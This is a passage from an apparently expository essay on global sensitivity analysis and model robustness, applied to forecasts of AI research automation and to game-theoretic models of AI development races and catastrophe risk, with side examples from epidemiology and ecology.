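The interaction is large because an explosion needs both fast enough efficiency progress and favorable values of the other inputs. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, whatever the other inputs were. Among the fifth with the fastest progress, 85 percent did, and whether a draw did depended on the other inputs. The five other inputs also interact with each other, since their separate indices add up to only 0.16 while their joint index is 0.24.

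The time horizon's growth rate has a first-order index of 0.00, but it could still affect the outcome in combination with k or σ, as in the product example. Only a total index near zero would show that it can be held constant with little effect on the outcome.

The distribution for efficiency growth is probably too narrow. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, giving half the weight to 1.17, which comes from the falling price of running open-weight models. Its spread is a weighted average of the uncertainty within each source, so it leaves out the disagreement between sources. The lowest estimate, 0.09, is almost six standard deviations below the centre, so practically no draw comes near it. By a rough calculation, drawing from the four sources in proportion to their weights would raise the index of efficiency progress to slightly above 0.5 but hardly change the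 share of explosions.

### Why the bottleneck is a sturdier finding

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49 percent share of explosions, and the baseline values support this view. The share of explosions depends on whether each return exceeds 1, and efficiency returns are only 7 percent above 1 at baseline, so a small error in either growth rate can reverse the result. Capability returns are 3.2 times efficiency returns at baseline, so a small error cannot change which one is lower.

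Growth in research staff (n) has the second-highest index, but it also drops out of the comparison because both returns have it in the denominator. Efficiency is lower whenever v is below k·s·h/(1 − σ), whatever the value of n.

In an approximate calculation with Tadepalli's distributions, the share of explosions rises from 49 percent to about two thirds if the centre of the distribution for efficiency growth moves from 0.92 to 1.17, the most heavily weighted estimate. If the centre moves down to 0.7, the share falls below 30 percent. Efficiency remains the lower return in roughly 70 percent of draws in the first case and almost 90 percent in the second. Capability would become the lower return in most draws only if efficiency growth were nearly twice the baseline.

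The finding still depends on the model. Tadepalli counts an AI that outperforms the best human researchers at a task as more efficient, not more capable, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about which research to pursue. The model also cannot describe fully automated research, because it assumes that some tasks always remain for humans. The data also cover different periods. The growth in staff comes mostly from the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

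### Correlated inputs

The decomposition needs independent inputs because independence guarantees a unique set of uncorrelated terms (Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa, 2025, *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis*). Tadepalli drew the inputs independently because they came from unrelated data sources, but the quantities themselves may be related. Faster algorithmic progress would plausibly raise both efficiency growth and software's share of the growth in time horizons. The two returns would then tend to be high together, and explosions would probably be slightly more common.

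Correlation between inputs can make the usual sensitivity indices inconsistent. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, and the two inputs have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Learning either input reveals a lot about the other, so each first-order index is 0.9. But someone who already knows one input learns little more about Y from the other, so each total index is only 0.1. The first-order indices add up to 1.8, and each total index is smaller than the first-order index it should include. Ordinary pick-freeze also fails here, because replacing one column breaks the correlation and can create combinations of inputs that could never occur.

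Shapley effects avoid the contradiction. The statistician Art Owen proposed them for sensitivity analysis in 2014, adapting a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one at a time and records the share of the variance each removes. An input's Shapley effect is its average share over every possible order. In the example, X₁ removes 0.9 of the variance if learned first and 0.1 if learned second, so its effect is 0.5. The effects are never negative and always add up to 1.

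When inputs are independent, the Shapley rule divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. If Tadepalli's other five inputs are treated as a single input, efficiency progress has a Shapley effect of 0.45 + 0.31/2, or about 0.6.

One drawback is that an input can have a positive Shapley effect without affecting the output. If Y = X₁, an input X₂ that has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁ has a Shapley effect of 0.32. This is reasonable for deciding what to measure, since X₂ is informative about Y, but misleading for deciding what to change. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because ten inputs have about 3.6 million possible orders, so analysts usually sample some of them.

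### Skewed and yes-or-no outcomes

Variance is a poor measure of uncertainty when a few runs have extreme results. If most simulated races end within ten years but a few last for centuries, the sensitivity indices will mainly reflect what causes the very long ones. Taking the logarithm of the finishing time reduces the weight of those races, but the indices then describe ratios of times instead of differences in years.

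For a yes-or-no outcome, the modeller can often analyse the margin as well as the winner, as in the two-lab race. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (Norton, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) describes a second option, Monte Carlo filtering. The modeller sorts the draws by whether the conclusion holds, as in scenario discovery, then compares the distribution of each input in the two groups, usually by measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. In the two-lab race, this gap is 0.83 for the lead and 0.76 for the growth ratio, so the draws that B wins have unusual values of both inputs.

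Filtering can miss pure interactions. If X₁ and X₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and a run succeeds when their product is positive, each input has the same distribution in successes as in failures.

Indices also average over the whole range of inputs, so they cannot show which input values lead to which outcome. Rohr and Nardini instead cluster the outputs and then compare the inputs behind each cluster. They found four typical patterns of tumour growth, and their method identified much the same important inputs as the Sobol method.

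### Models with chance events

In a model with random events, pick-freeze compares two runs that differ in both input i and the seed, and attributes the whole difference to input i. If chance produces as much variance as all the inputs combined, an input with no effect will appear to have a total index of 0.5.

The extended Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (eFAST) estimates sensitivity indices by varying each input at its own frequency. *A methodology for performing global uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in systems biology* (Marino, Hogue and colleagues, 2008) tried it on a simulation of how the body walls off tuberculosis bacteria, with 12 uncertain inputs. According to Norton and colleagues, eFAST wrongly included variance due to chance in the total indices. It also took 53,456 runs, compared with 300 for a method based on rank correlations, but that method assumes that raising an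 input always pushes the output in the same direction.

Averaging several runs for each combination of inputs reduces the problem. With ten runs per combination, the false index of 0.5 falls to 0.09. An average is misleading for a race with two typical endings, so the modeller could instead use the share of runs that each lab wins as the output. The modeller could also treat the seed as an input with its own index, which shows how much of the variance comes from chance. Matching seeds between the rows also helps, provided the random draws still match after an input changes.

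### Models that are too slow

If one run takes an hour, 10,000 runs take more than a year on a single machine. Modellers usually solve this by fitting a surrogate, a fast approximation of the simulation, to a smaller number of real runs and then using it to calculate the indices. The surrogate might be a polynomial, a neural network or a simplified set of equations.

The time a surrogate saves depends on how many real runs it needs. Norton and colleagues describe a model of arterial tissue for which one round of calibration took at least 4,000 evaluations, or about 96 hours. A surrogate fitted to 1,000 evaluations made each prediction in about 0.2 milliseconds, but total time fell only by a factor of four because the modellers still had to run the original model 1,000 times. Reusing the surrogate afterwards took almost no time.

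No single type of surrogate has proved best in comparisons. In a ten-input simulation of social care in Britain, neural networks were the most accurate, especially when trained on about 1,000 samples. Boosted decision trees were slightly less accurate but faster to train. *An efficient and flexible framework for inferring global sensitivity* (Bergman, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a surrogate method specifically for estimating the sensitivity of slow agent-based models.

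Races are difficult to approximate because a smooth surrogate blurs the boundary where the winner changes. Norton and colleagues review one approach that trains a classifier to separate qualitatively different outcomes, such as extinction and survival, and then fits a separate surrogate to each. The modeller should check any surrogate against simulation runs left out of the fitting, including some near the boundary. A surrogate can also fail badly outside the range of inputs used to fit it.

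### An index belongs to its ranges

A Sobol index measures how much an input contributes to the spread of outputs in one analysis, not how important the input is in the world. In the two-lab race, the lead accounts for 54 percent of the variance in A's winning margin. If better evidence halved the range of the growth ratio around its centre, the lead's share would rise to about 83 percent, although the lead's effect on the race would be the same.

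An input that the modeller holds fixed has an index of zero. Tadepalli holds the stock of computing power constant and leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which the paper names as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. Neither can appear in the table of indices, however much it matters. The index of 0.45 for efficiency progress is a good reason to measure that progress better, but it does not show that slowing it would be the best policy. Tadepalli's case for that policy comes from the equations, in which an explosion is impossible if the efficiency returns are at or below 1.

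The indices can leave out most of a model's inputs, as they did for CovidSim, the epidemic model from Imperial College London that influenced British policy in March 2020. CovidSim has 940 inputs, so pick-freeze with an N of 1,000 would have taken 942,000 runs. In 2021, researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published an analysis that needed far fewer. With advice from the model's developers, they varied 60 inputs and kept the 19 that affected predicted deaths most. They then used an adaptive method that adds sample points mainly for influential inputs, which took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

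Three of the 19 inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. These were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before infected people isolated, and the latent period between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The latent period mattered most early in the epidemic and much less later, so a ranking of the inputs at one date would have been wrong for another. The inputs' individual effects (first-order indices) accounted for a little under 80 percent of the variance in one scenario and about 90 percent in the other, leaving at most about a fifth for interactions between inputs. The relative spread of predicted deaths was 3.1 times the average relative spread of the inputs in the stricter scenario and 2.0 times in the looser one.

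Each scenario fixed the virus's basic reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune) at 2.4 or 2.6, along with the number of intensive care cases that would trigger school closures and social distancing. None of these quantities had an index, yet the choice of scenario strongly affected the results. With the original parameter values, the model predicted about 9,500 deaths over 800 days in the stricter scenario and about 50,000 within 600 days in the looser one. Neither distribution matched recorded British deaths well. Infections rose too slowly at first in both scenarios, and the researchers concluded that the epidemic must have begun earlier than the model assumed, an error that no index for the 19 inputs could have revealed.

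## What if the equations themselves are wrong?

A wrong equation is even harder to find than a wrong starting date like the one in CovidSim, because it affects every run and no input represents it. The modeller has to change the equation and check whether the conclusion still holds.

In the two-lab race, each lab grows at a constant rate, so the faster-growing lab always wins if the race is long enough. If A starts at 1.5 times B's level and B grows 5 percent faster, B wins whenever the finish is more than about 3,300 times A's starting level. A modeller could vary the lead, the growth rates and the finish over millions of draws without finding a long enough race that the faster-growing lab loses, because its win follows from the equation dx/dt = r·x.

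Suppose instead that capable AI helps a lab do research, so that a lab's growth rate rises by 15 percent each time its level doubles. The equation becomes dx/dt = r·x^1.2. With B's starting level as the unit, B now wins only if

rB/rA > (1 − F^(−0.2))/(1.5^(−0.2) − F^(−0.2)).

As the finish F moves further away, the right-hand side falls towards 1.5^0.2, or about 1.084, instead of 1. A follower that grows 5 percent faster than the leader did at the same level now loses a race of any length. Even the original follower, with its 12 percent advantage, loses the original race by 18 days.

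The modeller could make the exponent an input and vary it across a range. That would test one family of equations, but it would not test whether the labs learn from each other or whether arriving first matters.

### What agreement between models can prove

Every model simplifies, so in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a central biological assumption. If they all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications.

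Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models supports a conclusion only if one of the models is true, in which case anything they all imply must also be true. Usually, scientists know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true. The models may then agree only because they share a false assumption. For example, models of an AI race may all give early dates only because they all assume that computing power keeps growing.

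Michael Weisberg replied in 2006 that finding the shared assumption is the purpose of comparing models. The modeller looks for a result that several models share, then for the structure that produces it in all of them. The modeller can then conclude that if this structure exists in the world and nothing else interferes, the result will follow, but needs observations to find out whether the structure exists.

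Weisberg's example comes from the Lotka-Volterra equations for prey V and predators P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP.

The prey population balances at V = m/(ab) and the predator population at P = r/a. A poison that kills both species lowers the prey's growth rate, r, and raises the predators' death rate, m, so prey become more common and predators rarer. Adding a limit on the number of prey changes the equations but not this result, because the predators' death rate still determines how many prey there are. By the same standard, Saviotti and Mani's simulation supports a conclusion only about markets where competition drives out old technologies.

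This is a good defence of robustness analysis as a way to explain things. It helps forecasters less, because a forecast date is useful only if the condition holds.

### Thirty-three parameters and eight

The AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 forecasting model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The new model extrapolates the trend in time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. A second curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do before an automated coder exists. Coding labour and computing power for experiments together produce research, which improves software, and better software raises effective compute.

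The model also tracks research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Once AI does all the coding, improvements in taste largely determine how soon it can replace human researchers and then surpass them. The median date for an automated coder was late 2030 with Lifland's parameter values and 2029 with those of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo.

Thomas Kwa spent about 15 hours on a version with eight parameters, which he described in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

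dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C·S))^v).

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power, and their product is effective compute. L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI does half the tasks, each remaining one gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β measures how quickly software becomes harder to improve. E is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks, and v sets how steeply automation rises around that point.

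Kwa gives the median date for 99 percent automation of AI research and development as late 2032 in his introduction and mid-2032 in his results. A rough calculation from the midpoints of his ranges gives late 2031 if growth stays constant. At those midpoints, AI did 37.5 percent of the tasks in January 2026, and effective compute has to grow about two-millionfold before AI does 99 percent. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. Kwa's median is later, probably because computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

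| Part of the model | AI Futures Model | Kwa's version |
|---|---|---|
| How much effective compute automation needs | Extrapolated from time horizons | Estimated from current automation and its steepness |
| Growth in time horizons | Faster than exponential at the median | Left out |
| Limit of automation | AI eventually does all coding | AI never quite does all research tasks |
| Substitution between tasks | Slight | None |
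| Labour and computing power | A shortage of one limits the other | Unlimited computing power gives unlimited progress |
| Research taste | About six parameters | Left out |

Kwa made most of these changes to be conservative, so they should delay automation, but his treatment of labour and computing power works in the other direction. Lifland's group had rejected this treatment because it implies that infinite computing power would give infinite progress even with a constant staff. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters, too little to affect the results much. Lifland accepted this for Kwa's model, which leaves out full automation of coding, but not for his own, which includes it and in which the ratio therefore changes far more.

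### A number that changes the form

The parameter Kwa most wanted to remove was the doubling difficulty growth factor, g. It sets how much growth in effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes, relative to the doubling before. If g is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of growth, so the trend is exponential. If g is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute, as in the original AI 2027 curve. By the group's median estimate, an automated coder needs a horizon of about 125 years, which is roughly 18 doublings above one working hour. If the first doubling takes one unit of growth on a logarithmic scale, all 18 take 18 units when g is 1, 9.7 when g is 0.92 (the group's median), and 6.3 when g is 0.85.

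According to METR, changing this number can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate it well, because the time horizon is too poorly defined. When Kokotajlo tried an exponential trend and left his other parameters unchanged, his date moved from 2029 to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought it back to 2030. He wasn't sure he should keep the other parameters fixed, since a different trend would also change his view of what horizon an automated coder needs.

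Some structural choices don't fit on a numerical scale. Including research taste, for example, adds about six parameters that the model otherwise lacks. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a farm simulation where the number of fertiliser applications, from none to three, determines how many dates and doses there are. Standard global sensitivity analysis needs a fixed list of independent inputs. Filling in default values for the missing doses makes the calculation possible but biases it, and a dose that exists in few runs can look unimportant because it is rare. Pianet and colleagues correct for how often each input is active. With only two or three versions of a race model, it is simpler to analyse each version separately and compare the conclusions.

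### Is the date in the early 2030s robust?

Kwa concludes that the results of the AI Futures Model are fairly robust to simplification. In his sensitivity analysis, the steepness of automation and β matter much more than the other inputs. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. Moving it to 2036 requires automation so slow that software efficiency must grow 37-fold for AI to go from automating 50 percent of tasks to 73 percent. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

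The returns to labour matter little. When AI does 99 percent of the tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as many people, but α is only about 0.21 at the midpoint of Kwa's ranges, so research goes about 2.6 times as fast as with no automation. Most of the growth in research output comes from computing power.

Lifland replied that the model gives an implausibly high probability to 99 percent automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his own views were more uncertain than the model's output and that slower futures might need other simple models. They also disagreed about coding uplift, or how much AI increases programmers' output. Kwa argued that uplift already made a date as late as 2049 unlikely. If AI did at most 20 percent of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent a year later, the trend reaches 95 percent at a time horizon of 14 years, far short of 125 years. Lifland answered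 that there was very little evidence about current uplift or the curve it follows.

Orzack and Sober's objection applies to the agreement between these two models. Both models assume that automation follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and that software becomes harder to improve. Kwa's projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model, and he based his parameter ranges partly on other forecasting models. Neither model includes AI's effects on the wider economy.

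The comparison does show that a model can produce a date in the early 2030s without assuming superexponential time horizons or treating research taste separately. Weisberg's approach would restate this result as a conditional claim that AI will do almost all AI research by the mid-2030s if computing power keeps growing and each increase in effective compute automates a similar share of the remaining work. Kwa's exception for progress stalling covers the cases where either condition fails.

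### New equations and new measurements

With median parameters and superexponential time horizons, the AI 2027 model put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the five-year difference to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it becomes a superhuman coder | 2 years |
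| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |

The largest change, of five years, came mainly from correcting the form of the equations. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, although improvements become harder to find. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help researchers in the meantime. Measured time horizons had grown more slowly than the old parameters predicted, but this accounted for only 0.6 years of the change. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new data had.

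In 2026, the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because of new data and revised parameters. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, including the dispute over superexponential growth. They added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, which they now prefer. Their dates moved only slightly earlier. Adding these methods is a more informative test than removing parameters, because the new estimates use different data, although much of the model stayed the same.

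A larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, all the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The December model had revised the speed-up from AI downwards, which delayed its forecast by two years.

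### Who competes with whom

Structural assumptions can also change which policy a model supports. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who choose between safe and unsafe work. Two developers race through W rounds for a prize B, and share a smaller benefit b in each round. A safe developer bears a cost c per round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and advances at a higher speed s, but loses everything with probability p. It also earns nothing in a round if others discover its unsafe work.

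In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. The average payoffs per round, in units of B/W, are then approximately:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if p > 1 − 1/s. But developers in the model imitate those who earn more, and safe work spreads more easily than unsafe work only if its payoffs have the higher sum:

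1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk is below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and gives developers the highest earnings. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. When the risk is above 0.78, in the compliance zone, safe work spreads and gives the highest earnings. Between the thresholds is the dilemma zone, where unsafe work spreads even though developers would earn more if everyone were safe. Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in this zone.

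The advice reverses in a very long race, where the benefits along the way matter more than the prize. Han and colleagues set b to 4 and c to 1. With those values and a 60 percent chance of discovery per round, safe work spreads whatever the risk. But developers would earn more by being unsafe if the risk is below 22 percent, so the researchers recommend encouraging risk-taking in that range. The model measures welfare as the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to everyone else.

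The number of competitors also matters. With N developers, the same comparison replaces the 3 in the second threshold with N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). The threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten, while the first threshold stays at 0.33. Han and colleagues describe their results as robust to the number of participants, and the dilemma does persist, but they also find that the compliance zone disappears. The conclusion that very risky races need no regulation therefore holds only when there are few competitors.

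In the original model, any developer can compete with and imitate any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed developers on networks, where each interacts only with its neighbours. On a square grid, the results barely changed. On scale-free networks, where most developers have few links and a few hubs have many, unsafe work became less common under most conditions. The dilemma zone of the short race shrank but did not disappear. In the long race, unsafe work became more common where it raised earnings, but sometimes also where safe work would have been better.

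Hubs probably make this difference because each developer's success is the sum of its earnings from all its neighbours. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the risk is 0.5, which puts the race in the dilemma zone. An unsafe hub earns 0.75 from each safe neighbour, but only 0.375 once that neighbour copies it. A safe hub earns 0.5 from each neighbour that copies it. Being copied therefore raises a safe hub's total earnings and lowers an unsafe hub's.

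When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the results were again close to those of the original model. The network therefore matters only if earnings add up across links. Adding them up is plausible for a company that competes in many markets, but less so if each link is costly to maintain. The scale-free networks also had 1,000 developers, whereas a race between five or six leading labs has too few developers for hubs of this kind. Both versions assume that developers imitate higher earners, which experiments with people or language models could test.

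### The same equations in different code

Even with the right equations, the code can affect the result, because programs usually advance a model in steps and the step size can decide a close race. Suppose a program updates the two-lab race once a year by adding r·x to each lab's level. A then doubles every year instead of growing 2.7-fold, and B grows 2.12-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Both labs finish in year seven, so the winner may depend on which one the program checks first. With monthly steps, B finishes in month 57 and A in month 58, so at least the order is correct.

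In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, Ray (2026) tested several coding choices in a model of a contest over peer review. Scientists who believe that politics influences funding can refuse to review proposals, submit large numbers of new ones to the funding agency, or both. The agency responds with AI review and higher pay for reviewers, while the public accepts the AI, rejects it, or sues. In one scenario, all the scientists refuse to review, and the agency has about 24 times as many proposals as it can process.

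In the original code, reviewers' pay returns to its base level as soon as the budget falls below a floor. Ray replaced this abrupt rule with three smoother versions. The review system still collapsed, but the ratio of proposals to capacity rose to between 513 and 2,395, or 21 to 99 times its original value. By comparison, making the time steps four times finer changed the ratio by less than 1 percent. The ratio exaggerates the effect of the smoother rules, because capacity was already close to zero under the original one. The agency could process about 4 percent of its proposals under the original rule and less than 0.2 percent under the smoother ones. The persistent fluctuations in the original scenario also disappeared. The conclusion that the system collapses is therefore robust, but the size of the backlog depends on the pay rule.

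Ray also tested four variants of the model that change how its parts affect one another, for example by letting a backlog reduce public trust. In all four, the agency's capacity and the public's trust could still fail separately, which is Ray's main claim. But in two of them, the baseline scenario ended with trust recovering instead of with both lost.

The method of generating random events made a bigger difference than the step size. Ray ran the baseline 100 times with each of two methods, using 400 scientists and 400 members of the public. One method redraws everyone's behaviour at random after every step, and the agency kept both capacity and trust in 49 percent of these runs. The other lets individuals occasionally compare themselves with a peer and perhaps copy them. With this method, the agency never kept both, losing both in 62 percent of runs and recovering only trust in the other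 38 percent. The two methods follow the same equations on average, but redrawing everyone at every small step probably adds far more noise.

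## Do published conclusions about racing AI labs survive the tests?

Many published models of AI races consist of a few formulas, so a reader can change the values and see whether the conclusions hold. An early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Reducing safety adds at most 1 to a team's score, so it has less effect on who wins when μ is large.

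Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose safety s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing, so its expected payoff rises by s·e·d/μ. The extra risk of disaster lowers that payoff by d/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. These effects are equal when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

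The formulas change if each team knows its own capability (private information) or everyone's (public information). With an enmity of 0.5, the probabilities of disaster are:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

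Raising μ or lowering enmity never makes disaster more likely in this model. Adding teams usually makes it more likely, but with private information and a μ of 4, five teams are slightly safer than two. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Teams that know nothing are always the safest, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on μ, and also on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a version with two states. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Public information was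 more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guaranteed victory. The case for preventing rivals from learning each other's capabilities is therefore weak in any race where luck matters.

### Three labs on a calendar

The race between these teams has no dates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs over a takeoff period, in which capability F rises from 0 to 1 on the same index as in his model of two countries. Capability grows at the rate

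dF/dt = φ(F)·√(xK).

K is a lab's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that the lab spends on capability research. The function φ makes research ten times as productive at the end of the period as at the start. The danger at any moment is

λ = (h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt)·e^(−S),

where h is the hazard from having an AI of capability F in use, k is the hazard from each further step up, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The labs spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety, which adds 0.086 to S each month. A year of this work cuts the hazard at every later capability level by 64 percent. A slower lab therefore reaches each level with more safety knowledge but spends more months exposed to the danger there.

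The labs also compete for a commercial prize. A lab that arrives after T months wins it with a probability proportional to e^(−κT). The contest sensitivity, κ, is 0.075 per month, so arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5. The prize makes up half of what the labs have at stake, and they keep the other half whoever wins. A catastrophe at any lab destroys both halves for all of them.

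Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard if all the labs arrive a month later. When only one of N labs slows down, the hazard falls by V/N. That lab loses r, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff comes later. It also loses κ(N − 1)π/N because its odds get worse, where π is the prize's share of the total stake. It accepts the delay only if

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together and no lab's odds change, so delay is worthwhile whenever V > r. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, so V must exceed 8.3 percent for delay to be worthwhile to a racing lab, but only 0.25 percent under a common rule. V falls as research slows, so the labs keep slowing until V falls to their threshold.

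| Situation | Hurdle for V, per month | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule almost stops capability research. Takeoff still ends after 69 months because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that time.

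### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Racing is more dangerous than a common rule for two reasons. The labs compete for the prize, and each of the three counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Removing both effects lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

If the contest is removed first, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the whole reduction. But if the hazard externality is removed first, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds acts as if every gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, were three times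 as large.

Gan also reports the average over the two orders, 65 percent. This applies the Shapley rule, which divides an interaction equally, to two causes instead of two uncertain inputs. The average is a reasonable convention for assigning credit, but it does not correspond to the effect of any policy. The 91 percent is the relevant figure for a regulator who could abolish the advantage of arriving first and do nothing else, and the 39 percent for one who had already made labs liable for all the hazard they add.

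### A speed that Gan assumed

Gan assumed in his model that racing labs take 18 months. He took this figure and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that labs moving at this speed spend half their computing power on capability research, and he chose the value of κ that makes this share the best choice for a racing lab. At that share, V is 8.3 percent a month. Discounting and the hazard externality together account for only 0.75 percentage points of this, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5.

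When another input changes, the modeller can either hold κ fixed or refit it so that labs again spend 50 percent of their computing power on research. Suppose the prize's share of the stake is halved. If κ stays at 0.075, racing labs spend only 8 percent on research, takeoff lasts 29 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If κ is refitted, it doubles and the labs race exactly as before, because their speed depends only on the product of κ and the prize share. A test that refits κ therefore cannot show that the prize share matters.

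Modest changes in κ have a large effect on the research share. According to Gan's figures, raising κ by 9 percent increases the share from 50 to 75 percent, and lowering κ by 19 percent cuts it to 25 percent. Dates change less, with takeoff taking about 16 months at the higher κ and 22 at the lower, partly because quadrupling research spending only doubles the pace.

Gan held κ fixed when he varied the prize share, the labs' spending on safety and the productivity of safety research. He refitted κ when he varied the full-speed probability of catastrophe and the mix of hazards, and in nearly all of a wider set of one-at-a-time tests. Each refitted test imposes the assumed speed, so these tests can show what would explain a race at that speed but not that labs would race at it.

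One of the paper's main results depends heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe. Gan repeated the analysis with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent. The contest then accounted for 69 percent of the gap if removed first, 20 percent if removed second and 44 percent on average. He concluded that at this lower risk, the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does.

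But refitting also made the contest much weaker. When the danger is lower, V at 50 percent research is only 1.7 percent a month, and κ has to fall to about 0.01 to match it. A year's lead then multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.1, compared with 2.5 before. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from Gan's published figures of what happens if κ stays at 0.075:

| | 75% danger | 25% danger, κ refitted | 25% danger, κ held fixed |
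|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs' research share | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Takeoff | 18 months | 18 months | 14.6 months |
| Probability of catastrophe when labs race | 75% | 25% | 29% |
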